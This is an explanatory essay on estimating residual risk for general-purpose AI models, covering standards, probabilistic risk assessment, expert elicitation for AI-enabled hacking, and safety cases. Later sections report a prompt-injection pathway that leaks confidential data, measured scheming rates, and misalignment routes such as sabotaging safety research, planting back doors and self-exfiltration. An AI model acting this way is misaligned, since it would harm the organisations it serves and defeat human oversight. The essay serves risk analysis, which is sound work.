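# Can residual risk be estimated for AI systems whose capabilities are unknown at deployment?

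## What residual risk means and what an estimate of it assumes

Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. Engineers and regulators use the term for products as different as lifts, medical devices and nuclear plants. Protective measures rarely remove every danger, so before a product reaches the public, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the past few years, standards bodies and AI developers have begun to apply the idea to AI systems, including large general-purpose models that write text and code and operate software. Developers do not fully know what such a model can do when they release it, so it is unclear whether anyone can estimate its residual risk and what the estimate would mean.

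### The definitions

The usual definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it, and engineers usually call it Guide 51. Guide 51 defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event happens, and on their chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the protective measures are in place.

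A bare high-voltage wire is a hazard whether or not anyone goes near it. The risk depends on who might touch it and how badly it would hurt them, and the residual risk is what remains once the wire has a cover. With an AI system, the hazard is usually something the system is able or inclined to do, such as helping a criminal write malicious software.

In ISO/IEC Guide 51, "safe" means protected only from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", though the public tends to think it means protected from all hazards. The guide advises drafters to avoid the word where it adds nothing, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

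ISO also has a general vocabulary of risk management, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished unchanged as *Risk Management* (2022). It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. Its definition of residual risk is nearly the same as Guide 51's, but it adds a note that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". Residual risk can therefore include dangers that nobody has spotted, while an assessor can estimate only the ones that have been identified. The unidentified part is probably small for a kettle, but much of the disagreement about general-purpose AI models is over how large it is.

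### The loop, with a medical device

In risk management, an assessor identifies the risks, analyses how probable and how severe each one is, and compares the result with a limit the organisation set beforehand. If a risk exceeds the limit, the organisation reduces it and the assessor repeats the process on the risk that remains. ISO/IEC rank the ways to reduce risk. Safe design comes first because protection built into the product tends to keep working. Guards and protective devices come next because even good ones can fail and people sometimes bypass them. Information for users comes last because users might not follow it.

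Medical devices are the ordinary case. Under ISO 14971, *Medical devices* (2019), manufacturers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but they choose the level themselves. Van Vroonhoven, the convener of the working group behind the standard, describes a six-step process in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, from writing a plan to monitoring devices after sale.

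The manufacturer of an electrical medical device with high-voltage parts, for example, first writes down its criteria for acceptable risk, which makes it harder to adjust them later to suit the result. It then documents the intended use, including which disease and patients the device is for, whether the users are nurses or lay people, and whether the setting is a hospital or a home. It also documents reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a user pressing the wrong button. After that, it lists the hazards and the sequences of events that could expose someone to them, both when the device is working properly and when it has a fault.

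For electric shock, the manufacturer can split the probability of harm into two factors, P = P1 × P2. P1 is the chance that someone touches a live part, and P2 is the chance that the contact injures them. If P1 were 1 in 10,000 uses and P2 were 1 in 10, P would be 1 in 100,000 uses. Records from similar devices already on the market help estimate both factors. Even for electric shock, precise data are often missing, and *Using Medical Device Standards for Design and Risk Management* recommends ranked verbal levels of probability for those cases.

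If the risk is too high, the manufacturer redesigns the device so that nobody can reach the live parts. If that isn't possible, it adds a cover or, as a last resort, a warning. It must verify separately that the measure is in place and that it works. Then it estimates the remaining risk, which is called the residual risk. If that is still too high and no further measure is practicable, the manufacturer may try to show that the medical benefit outweighs it. Otherwise it must change the device, narrow the intended use or abandon the project. It must also judge all the residual risks together because, as van Vroonhoven warns, several small ones can add up to an unexpectedly large one. After the sale it keeps collecting information, partly to find hazards it missed, and repeats the process if it finds one.

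ISO 14971 therefore leaves room for mistakes. It works fairly well for devices, probably because the mistakes tend to be small. A device has a narrow purpose, similar devices have a track record, and the voltage inside the casing does not increase after the sale.

CEN and CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), a proposed European standard to support the EU's AI Act, repeats Guide 51's definitions of hazard, risk and residual risk, and widens the definition of harm to include interference with fundamental rights. The draft would require providers to have criteria for each residual risk and for the overall residual risk, under the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.

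Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, go further, arguing that residual risk analysis is feasible for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Their example is a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That knowledge comes from a training set too large for developers to clean completely. So the developers use human feedback to train the model away from harmful answers, add further safety training because the feedback method is imperfect, and leave a "risk owner" to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. This is essentially the same loop, and it is a sensible way to organise the work, but it doesn't estimate how large the remaining risk is.

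### A worked example

An invented case shows what a quantity would require. Suppose that people attempt ten attacks a year with an AI system's help. Each attempt has to pass three steps, with chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, where each figure is the chance of passing that step for an attempt that has got so far. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

and ten attempts a year give 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 successes a year, or one a decade on average. Risk managers call this the inherent risk, the level before any protective measure. Now the developer adds a safeguard that stops 80% of attempts before the first step. Two attempts a year remain, so the figure falls to

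10 × (1 − 0.8) × 0.01 = 0.02

successes a year, or one every fifty years. Strictly speaking this is a frequency, which is only half of a risk. If each success did $100 million of damage, the expected loss would be $2 million a year. Severity brings uncertainties of its own, but the frequency is shaky enough already.

### What the 0.02 rests on

The calculated figure of 0.02 is the residual risk only if the list of scenarios is complete, the system stays the same, the assessor knows how people will use it, and someone has measured the safeguard's effect.

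The example contains only one route to harm. If a second route, which the safeguard does not affect, yields 0.05 successes a year, the true figure is 0.07, and the calculation would not reveal the omission. Uncertainty about such omissions is called completeness uncertainty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that general-purpose models strain the established techniques for finding hazards, which engineers developed for bounded and predictable systems. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a system, so for the flow in a pipe it considers no flow, more flow and less flow. A model that will attempt almost any task in words has no comparable list of parameters. Databases of past AI incidents help somewhat, but many depend on voluntary reports and may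 over-represent incidents that caught the public's attention.

Stability is an unusual concern because most products have it. General-purpose models may not, because other companies routinely train them further and build them into their own products. If someone connects the model to a better tool and the chance of passing the third step rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the residual figure returns to 0.1 a year, the level before the safeguard existed. Ziosi and colleagues add that tests may allow a model less computing power, fewer attempts and weaker tools than later users will realistically have.

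The number of attempts a year depends on how people behave. If they make a hundred attempts instead of ten, the residual figure is 0.2. A device manufacturer can start from an intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and according to Ziosi and colleagues most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The number of attempts may also depend on the system, since a more helpful one could attract more attackers.

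The 80% figure for the safeguard has to come from a measurement that resembles real use. If the safeguard stops eight attempts in ten, but the two that get through come from the most skilled attackers, whose chance of success is 0.04 rather than the average 0.01, the residual figure is 0.08. The safeguard has then removed only 20% of the risk, even though it stopped 80% of the attempts. The ISO vocabulary warns that controls "do not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", and there is little experience with AI safeguards, many of which are recent. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on models already in commercial use.

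Feakins and colleagues mention a more encouraging result. The developer OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research used a training method that cut the rate of scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend) from over 10% to under 1% in their own tests. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the remainder may count as residual risk that the developer accepts. That may be right, but the measured rate applies outside the tests only to the extent that the tests resemble real use.

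Errors in these inputs compound. If the number of attempts and the chance at the third step both triple, and the safeguard's effect is halved, the estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.54, a 27-fold increase. An assessor who rounds every input up will overstate the risk by a similar factor.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Talk of "unknown capabilities" runs together three situations that call for different remedies.

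In the mildest case, the assessor knows about a capability but is unsure how strong it is. If tests put the chance at the third step between 0.05 and 0.3, the residual risk is between 0.01 and 0.06 a year. The assessor can report that range, and more testing will probably narrow it.

A model can also have a capability that no test has shown, either because nobody tested for it or because the model did less in testing than it could have. A language model's performance depends on how someone asks and on what it has to work with. Capability elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers rewrite the instructions, allow many attempts, allow longer reasoning, or train the model further on similar tasks. They also build scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. With scaffolding, a model that could otherwise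 only describe how to search a computer network for weaknesses can run the search, read the results, keep notes and try again.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test got a model to do and what someone could get it to do. In the worked example, the third step still belongs in the calculation, but its number is wrong. If weak tests gave a range of 0.05 to 0.3 for that step and a determined user could reach 0.8, the true residual risk is 0.16 a year, which is outside the assessor's honest range for residual risk.

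Finally, there are dangers that nobody has thought of, often called unknown unknowns. The calculation leaves them out entirely, so it has no estimate or range for them that could be adjusted. Better elicitation is of limited use because testers generally need some idea of what they are looking for, though open-ended probing may uncover something unexpected. These dangers are the "unidentified risk" in the ISO note, and they are part of the residual risk whether or not anyone can estimate them.

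A danger can move from one kind of ignorance to another. Once somebody thinks of it, it becomes a capability to test for, and a good test gives an estimate with a range of uncertainty. But a developer has to decide about release at a particular time, when some of each kind of ignorance remains.

### The question and four answers

Can anyone, on that day, put a defensible figure on the residual risk, or at least a defensible ceiling?

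Some analysts think they can assign a probability to residual risk. Using probabilistic risk assessment, they would break accidents into steps, as in the worked example, estimate the probability of each step from data and expert judgment, and carry the uncertainty in those estimates through to the result.

Advocates of safety cases would often replace a numerical estimate of residual risk with a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument might be that the system is unable to cause the harm in question.

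Sceptics argue that residual risk has no meaningful total because part of it is what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has a basis for assigning probabilities.

Others accept estimates only under stated conditions, for a limited time, and with a safety margin like the one the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires.

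## The view that residual risk can be given a probability

People who want a probability usually start from the fact that a developer that releases a model accepts whatever risk remains, whether or not anyone has written down a figure. If the developer thinks the risk is low enough, it must have some belief about how large the risk is, and it could state that belief for others to check.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this case bluntly in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They read the safety frameworks in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set out how they will handle severe dangers from their models, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the five described a process for estimating probabilities or gave a figure for the residual risk the company would accept. Mostly they listed dangers that staff could foresee and the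 tests that would give warning of them. Collman and colleagues compare this to crossing a minefield with a plan only for the mines you can detect.

Collman and colleagues give persuasion as an example. Anthropic mentioned in its policy that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues would accept the omission if Anthropic could defend a claim that the risk is below some percentage. Without such a claim, leaving the danger out amounts to assuming it is small. They want developers to publish an estimate of the total risk, including risk from pathways nobody has identified, along with the reliability of the safeguards and the chance that tests miss something. Where understanding is poor, the estimate should have a wide range.

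The invented attack figures from the previous section show what this would involve. There, the one known route gave 0.02 successful attacks a year after the safeguard. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that she has missed nothing important, a 40% chance that missed routes add another 0.02 a year, and a 10% chance that they add 0.5. The expected figure is

0.02 + (0.4 × 0.02) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.078

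which is nearly four times the figure for the known route, with a range from 0.02 to 0.52. This is more honest than 0.02. But most of the 0.078 comes from a 10% and a 0.5 that the assessor more or less made up, and a colleague who puts the 10% at 1% gets 0.033. Collman and colleagues don't mind this. They want a number even when it is a guess, because people can then argue about the guess. They also think a disaster is very likely and expect honest figures to show it, which gives developers an obvious reason not to publish any.

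Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give more practical reasons for quantifying risk. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and applying a limit like that requires an estimate to compare with it. Numerical predictions are also much easier to refute than a prediction of "significant" damage. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage doesn't rise, somebody can look for the mistake.

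### Fault trees and event trees

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the usual way to estimate the probability of an accident in systems that rarely fail. It works because the smaller events that combine to cause an accident happen often enough to count. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US nuclear regulator in 1975, was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees together, and analysts still use both.

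An event tree starts when something goes wrong and branches forward. Suppose a storage tank springs a leak once every ten years on average. An automatic valve should then close. It fails to close 5% of the time, and an operator has to close it by hand, which works nine times out of ten. The branch on which both fail has a frequency of

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005

uncontrolled leaks a year, or one every 2,000 years.

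A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, and can produce a number like the 5%. The valve fails if its sensor breaks or its motor has no power. The motor has no power only if the mains and the battery are both dead. If the mains has a 0.2 chance of being dead, the battery has a 0.1 chance, and the two are independent, the chance of no power is 0.02. Adding a 0.03 chance of a broken sensor gives about 0.05.

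Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) suits tanks because someone can test a thousand valves to find out how often they fail. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that it suits AI less well because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. The network's behaviour can also change with further training, and a capable system may find a way to fail that nobody anticipated. They compare the task, for a traditional risk assessor, to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. They still think PRA is worth adapting, mainly by changing how assessors look for hazards and by using much coarser numbers.

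### Searching by aspect

A general-purpose model has no list of parameters for a hazard team to work through, so Wisakanto and colleagues substitute a list of aspects of the system. Some aspects are capabilities, such as planning. Others are areas of knowledge, such as biochemistry, or affordances (what the system has access to), such as the open internet. The list also covers what could be harmed, such as power grids or people's health. Each aspect divides into narrower headings with examples of hazards, and the assessors add their own.

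The assessors imagine each aspect reaching the highest level plausible for this system while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. This is useful when capabilities are uncertain, because the assessors can do it before any test has shown the capability. They also consider harm from the system doing something both well and badly, and look for pairs of aspects that are worse together, such as good planning and a poor grasp of side effects.

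Next the assessors trace pathways in both directions. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant answers questions from a store of documents and can add outside documents to it. Working forwards, the assessors start with an attacker who plants a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant stores the document, and when somebody later asks a routine question, it retrieves the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. Working backwards, the assessors start from the leaked data and ask what could have led to it, which may reveal a route with no planted document.

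To estimate how likely a pathway is, they break it into steps. In a simplified version,

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The assessor can include doubt about the tests in the first factor. If the tests found no sign of a capability but she thinks there is a 5% chance that they missed it, she can enter 0.05 instead of zero. With 0.2 and 0.1 for the other factors, the result is 0.001. Other evidence can inform these inputs. For instance, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to get past it, though real conditions may differ from those of the test.

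Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose a likelihood band rather than a precise probability. The nine bands run from a chance of between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion. Assessors also choose one of six severity levels, and a table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. Team members estimate separately and discuss large differences, and the final result is the highest estimate that remains after the discussion.

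This seems a sensible way to compare pathways, but it does not give a total risk, because the headline figure on the final report card is the highest risk level of any single pathway. If ten independent pathways each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 100, yet the headline figure would be the same as for one pathway. Medical device manufacturers have to judge their residual risks together for this reason. Wisakanto and colleagues say that the method cannot fully deal with unknown unknowns, and they recommend leaving ample room for them in the assessment. When they published, a spreadsheet version of the method was in its first user tests.

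### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

Murray and colleagues think the search by aspect is systematic but could leave assessors with an overwhelming number of scenarios. They instead choose a few scenarios and try to put a number on every step in each. The same team applied this six-step procedure to criminal and state hacking in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

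They began by choosing nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. These range from amateurs who trick office workers with fake emails to espionage by the most capable states. Some are paired, such as ransomware against a small company and against a large one, to show whether AI lets attackers move up to better-defended targets.

They then built a risk model for each scenario. The expected yearly damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. With invented figures, 50 groups making 20 attempts each, with a 1% chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, would cause $2 million of expected damage a year. The chance of success comes from a chain of steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, such as getting into the network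 and moving from the first machine to others. If any step fails, the attack fails.

The third task was to set a baseline value for each factor, assuming attackers get no real help from AI. The team took these values mostly from police, government and industry data covering the two or three years before AI use became common among attackers. An expert reviewed each model.

Fourth, they needed a measurable proxy for the AI's ability. They looked at more than twenty benchmarks and picked two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests and measures each puzzle's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find, and the AI must detect, exploit or repair them.

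The fifth step connects the benchmarks to the risk. The team described a task to experts and asked how a given factor, such as the attacker's chance of getting into the network, would change if an AI could solve every task up to that level of difficulty. For each answer, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

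*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pilot in which a small panel estimated the chance that a criminal group would complete one step of an attack, creating working malware. The baseline chance was 25%. The experts raised it to 30% to 35% with the models available at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to 40% to 65% with a model that could solve all the Cybench tasks. At 65%, the whole attack would be 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the baseline, if nothing else in it changed. The experts disagreed widely, and Murray and colleagues dropped the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

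Last, a computer combines the answers. It fits a curve to each expert's guesses, and for quantities without a natural upper limit it uses one whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an expert thinks the most likely number of criminal groups is 20, and the fitted limits are 10 and 90, the mean is 30, because the upper limit is further from 20 than the lower limit is. The program then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves and calculates the yearly damage. It repeats this many times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation, and the distribution of the results is the estimate.

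### What the nine models found

The human panel covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. One scenario can require 50 estimates from each expert, all with ranges and reasons, so the team used simulated experts for the other scenarios. It gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional personas and asked each for estimates. One human expert then reviewed the estimates for implausible values.

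In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than in the baseline. It was much higher still with a hypothetical AI that could do all the tasks in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase, which came mainly from more attacks in some scenarios and from a higher success rate in others. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

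In the ransomware results, the human panel's distribution was so lopsided that at least three quarters of the simulated runs gave less damage than the mean, which a minority of very bad runs pulled up. Reporting the mean would therefore give quite a different picture of the risk from reporting a typical run of the same simulation.

Experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. They differed much less about probabilities, perhaps just because a probability can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is a problem for using the method on stronger models, because the estimates get vaguer as the models get more dangerous.

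It's also unclear how informative the experts' ranges are. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as one might hope. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues also point out that a group can agree and still be wrong.

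The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which is right, but if the humans are closer, the figures for the other eight scenarios are too low. Some simulated answers were also inconsistent, with a more capable AI adding less risk than a less capable one.

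The study used two models to represent the state of the art in October 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of Cybench, and OpenAI's o3 running in a coding tool, which scored 12.5% on BountyBench. Developers have since released several stronger generations. An assessor can account for these by entering a new score and reading off a new risk, but the scale ends at the hardest tasks the team selected. Today's best models are probably closer to that hypothetical top end than to the late-2025 level, and a benchmark can't distinguish between models beyond it.

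More fundamentally, the figures from the nine models are closer to the inherent risk of AI in general than to the residual risk of one system. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either by bypassing the safeguards or by using a modified open model. They also estimate what happens when all the attackers in a scenario use AI, not what one developer's product adds. To get the residual risk of one system, an assessor would still have to estimate how well its safeguards work and how much difference the system makes when attackers could use another one.

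### Why dependence matters

Multiplying the chances of successive steps can go badly wrong. Suppose an attack has three steps and the AI helping the attacker is either weak or strong. If it is weak, each step has a chance of 0.1, and if it is strong, each has a chance of 0.5. The assessor can't tell which it is and gives even odds. The average chance for each step is 0.3, so treating the steps as independent gives

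0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

But the AI is the same AI at every step. It is weak three times or strong three times, and the correct figure is the average of those two cases:

(0.5 × 0.1³) + (0.5 × 0.5³) = 0.0005 + 0.0625 = 0.063

The calculation that assumes independence understates the risk by more than half. With six steps, it would give 0.0007, when the right answer is 0.0078, about eleven times as much.

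In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, with little justification. An AI that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating the dependencies between parameters is laborious, because a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs of them.

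One remedy is to ask experts for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. In the example, those chances rise from 0.30 to 0.43 to 0.48, because each success makes it more likely that the AI is the strong one. Their product is the correct 0.063. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to assume that the previous step succeeded and to take the benchmark score as given. Using the score helps because success at one step would no longer change the chance of success at the next if the score showed for certain whether the AI was weak or strong. But a test may fail to bring out what the AI can do. The score is then too low, which makes the estimate for every step that relies on it too low, and these errors multiply when the estimates are combined.

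A Bayesian network can include such links in the calculation. It is a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. In the example, a box for "weak or strong" with arrows to all three steps would give 0.063. Murray and colleagues draw each of their scenarios as a network. Jackson, Raman and others have proposed a broader kind, which Jackson and colleagues summarise. It includes the defenders' measures as well as the attackers' abilities, and estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a limit at which, say, a developer would have to pause deployment. The standard kind of network can't contain loops, so it is hard to use for attackers and defenders who respond to each other. The tables also grow quickly. Someone has to supply 1,024 probabilities for a yes-or-no quantity that depends on ten others.

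### When a capability is missing from the indicators

If a model has a dangerous ability that neither Cybench nor BountyBench detects, the calculation will still produce a distribution of yearly losses. That distribution describes the damage experts expect from an AI with those two scores in the chosen scenarios. It includes the effect of the undetected ability only if the experts assumed that high-scoring models have it.

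This is already an issue for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for it, so even for fake emails the experts had to reason from an AI's performance on coding and security tasks. The choice of scenarios has a similar weakness. The team preferred attacks that had been common in the past and dropped ones that seemed unrealistic, for example because amateurs generally can't attack critical infrastructure. That is reasonable if the aim is to cover today's main threats. But an unknown capability might let amateurs carry out such an attack, and the estimate would not include that risk because the scenario had been dropped.

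Supporters of PRA have a reply, and part of it is technical. The networks accept a spread of possible benchmark scores as well as a single one. Say the measured score implies $10 million of damage a year, and the assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that the true ability is at a level implying $100 million. The expected damage becomes

(0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 100) = $37 million

This works reasonably well for an elicitation gap in a capability that the benchmarks cover. If they don't cover a capability, assessors can add a new indicator or scenario once they have thought of that capability, and the search by aspect may help them think of it sooner. For whatever is left, Collman and colleagues would have them add an allowance for unknown pathways.

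But somebody has to choose the 30%, or the size of the allowance, and no test has measured either. Supporters reply that the developer has to decide anyway. A developer who refuses to give a number is still making an assumption, and one that is harder to criticise. This is a good reason to write the number down, but it isn't evidence that the number is right.

Risk models are normally validated by checking their predictions against events. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models. Jackson and colleagues accept that a model can't be shown to be valid until it has been checked against outcomes. Even in cybersecurity, where attacks are common, sources disagree about how much damage they do, and databases of software flaws typically don't record whether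 AI played a part. As more attackers use AI, there are also fewer attacks to provide a baseline for what people can do without it.

The workshop's participants suggested partial checks. Researchers could run controlled trials in which novices attempt one step of an attack with and without an AI model, and compare the results with the experts' guess for that step. Analysts could also vary the inputs to see which ones change the answer, or build several risk models on different assumptions. Even if two risk models give different estimates of the total damage, the same safeguard may still reduce it most in both. That may be enough for a developer choosing between safeguards, but it is less help in deciding whether to release the system.

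Coverage is harder to fix. According to Jackson and colleagues, nobody has objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is large enough, and many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk. They consider such figures poorly suited to setting limits or showing that a system is safe, because both need an upper bound. The concession is notable because Jackson's co-authors include Murray and Wisakanto, who led the two methods described here. The figures may not even be lower bounds. The nine cyber models leave out some routes to harm, which makes the figure too low, but they also assume that every attacker has unrestricted AI, which may make it too high for the routes they include.

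If assessors could correct for that second problem, a lower bound would still be useful to a developer. When the risk from known pathways alone exceeds the acceptable limit, the developer has a reason to hold the system back, whatever the assessors missed. The case for releasing a system whose known risk is below the limit depends on how much risk the uncounted pathways add.

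## The view that a structured argument can show the risk is low

Advocates of safety cases think a developer can judge the total risk, including the uncounted pathways, without putting a number on it. The developer argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, reaches a verdict such as "the risk is low", and sets out the reasons so that others can challenge them. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in the same graphical notation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

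### Claims, arguments and evidence

For a lift with five cables, the claim is that the car won't fall. The evidence is a set of test certificates showing that each cable can hold the full load by itself. The argument connecting them is that one sound cable is enough, and all five are very unlikely to break between inspections. A reviewer who accepts every certificate can still reject the argument, for example because the five cables came from the same faulty batch.

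In a larger case, the writer splits the main claim into narrower claims, and splits those again, until a test result or a record can support each one. Feakins and colleagues sketch a tree of such claims for a frontier model, starting from the claim that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. They place two hazardous events below it, one involving knowledge of weapons and the other a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Under each event they list controls during development, at release and afterwards, with the evidence for each control at the bottom.

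Developers have decent reasons to call a risk "low" instead of giving a probability, though doing so can look evasive. A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know whether the risk is below a limit, which may be easier to show than its exact level. Reasoning in words is also normal in safety engineering, and nearly all the AI safety cases that Feakins and colleagues examined are qualitative.

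A good argument can also make it unnecessary to estimate some of the least certain numbers. Suppose one step in the hypothetical attacks from the first section requires malware that neither the attackers nor the AI can write. Then the AI adds no successful attacks, however many people try and whatever share of them the safeguard stops.

The drawback is that two readers can agree the risk is "low" without realizing that one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000.

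### An inability argument, step by step

The malware example is an inability argument, meaning a safety case that rests on the system being unable to cause the harm. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for inability arguments about hacking. The developer describes the attacks it is worried about and, for each one, picks smaller "proxy tasks" that stand in for the hard parts of the attack. It then decides how to test the model on those tasks, runs the tests, and connects the results to the safety case's main claim.

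Suppose the worry is that an amateur will use the model to break into a water company's network. The proxy tasks are finding a flaw in unfamiliar software and writing a program that exploits it. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. The model failed every proxy task in the tests.
2. The tests got as much out of the model as any likely attacker could.
3. So no likely attacker could get the model to do the proxy tasks.
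4. An amateur who can't break in alone would need the model to do at least one of them.
5. So the model does not make the break-in possible.
6. The same is true of every other attack on the developer's list, and the list includes every attack that matters.
7. So the model does not add an unacceptable risk of cyberattack.

If the testers under-measured the model's capability, premise 2 fails. The test results are still accurate, but they don't show what an attacker could do. Underestimating an ability in a probabilistic risk assessment makes the risk estimate too low by some factor, whereas an inability argument with a false premise gives no estimate, because the developer never worked out how many attackers there are or how well the safeguards hold. Premise 6 is subject to the completeness uncertainty, which no test of the model can resolve.

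Feakins and colleagues find a fault in the template. One branch contains the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, and the template supports this claim directly with evidence, without an argument explaining why the evidence is enough. The omission matters because a premise like number 2 would have to appear in that argument.

The argument that a model is unable to help a hacker is mostly outdated. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, as the first language model able to find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically.

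Inability arguments about other dangers are still in use, but evaluators are running out of tests hard enough to support them. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, and METR could not set the bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on the trend across earlier models, a few weaknesses it had seen in the tests, and a small amount of information from Anthropic. This judgment may well have been right, but it was more a forecast than a measurement of what the model could do.

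### Anthropic's chain of claims

Anthropic has made the most detailed public attempt at such an argument for a real system. It began in October 2025 with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk from the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Part of the case was that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work and could not reliably cover its tracks even when told to.

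Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is much longer, at 186 pages. Anthropic published it on 14 August, but its verdicts apply to the models that existed on 15 July, its coverage date. The main ones are Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that is slightly more capable overall and that Anthropic's staff use heavily. The verdicts do not apply to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after the coverage date.

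One section deals with misalignment, where a model has aims or habits its developers did not intend. The fear is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation will tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide a back door in code for a later model to use, copy itself to outside computers, or interfere with decisions in a major government.

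Anthropic divides misalignment by whether anyone has seen it and by how many situations it appears in. Pervasive misalignment appears in nearly all situations, and context-dependent misalignment only in some. For each kind, the risk depends on whether the misalignment exists, how much harm it would do, and whether something would stop the harm in time.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | How much harm would it do? | Would something stop the harm? |
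|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, staff have observed it | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low expected harm, counting likelihood and severity together | (as at left) | Likely |

A structured argument looks a lot like a probabilistic risk assessment with words in place of numbers, and it has the same weaknesses. The list of pathways may be incomplete, and the pathways may depend on each other.

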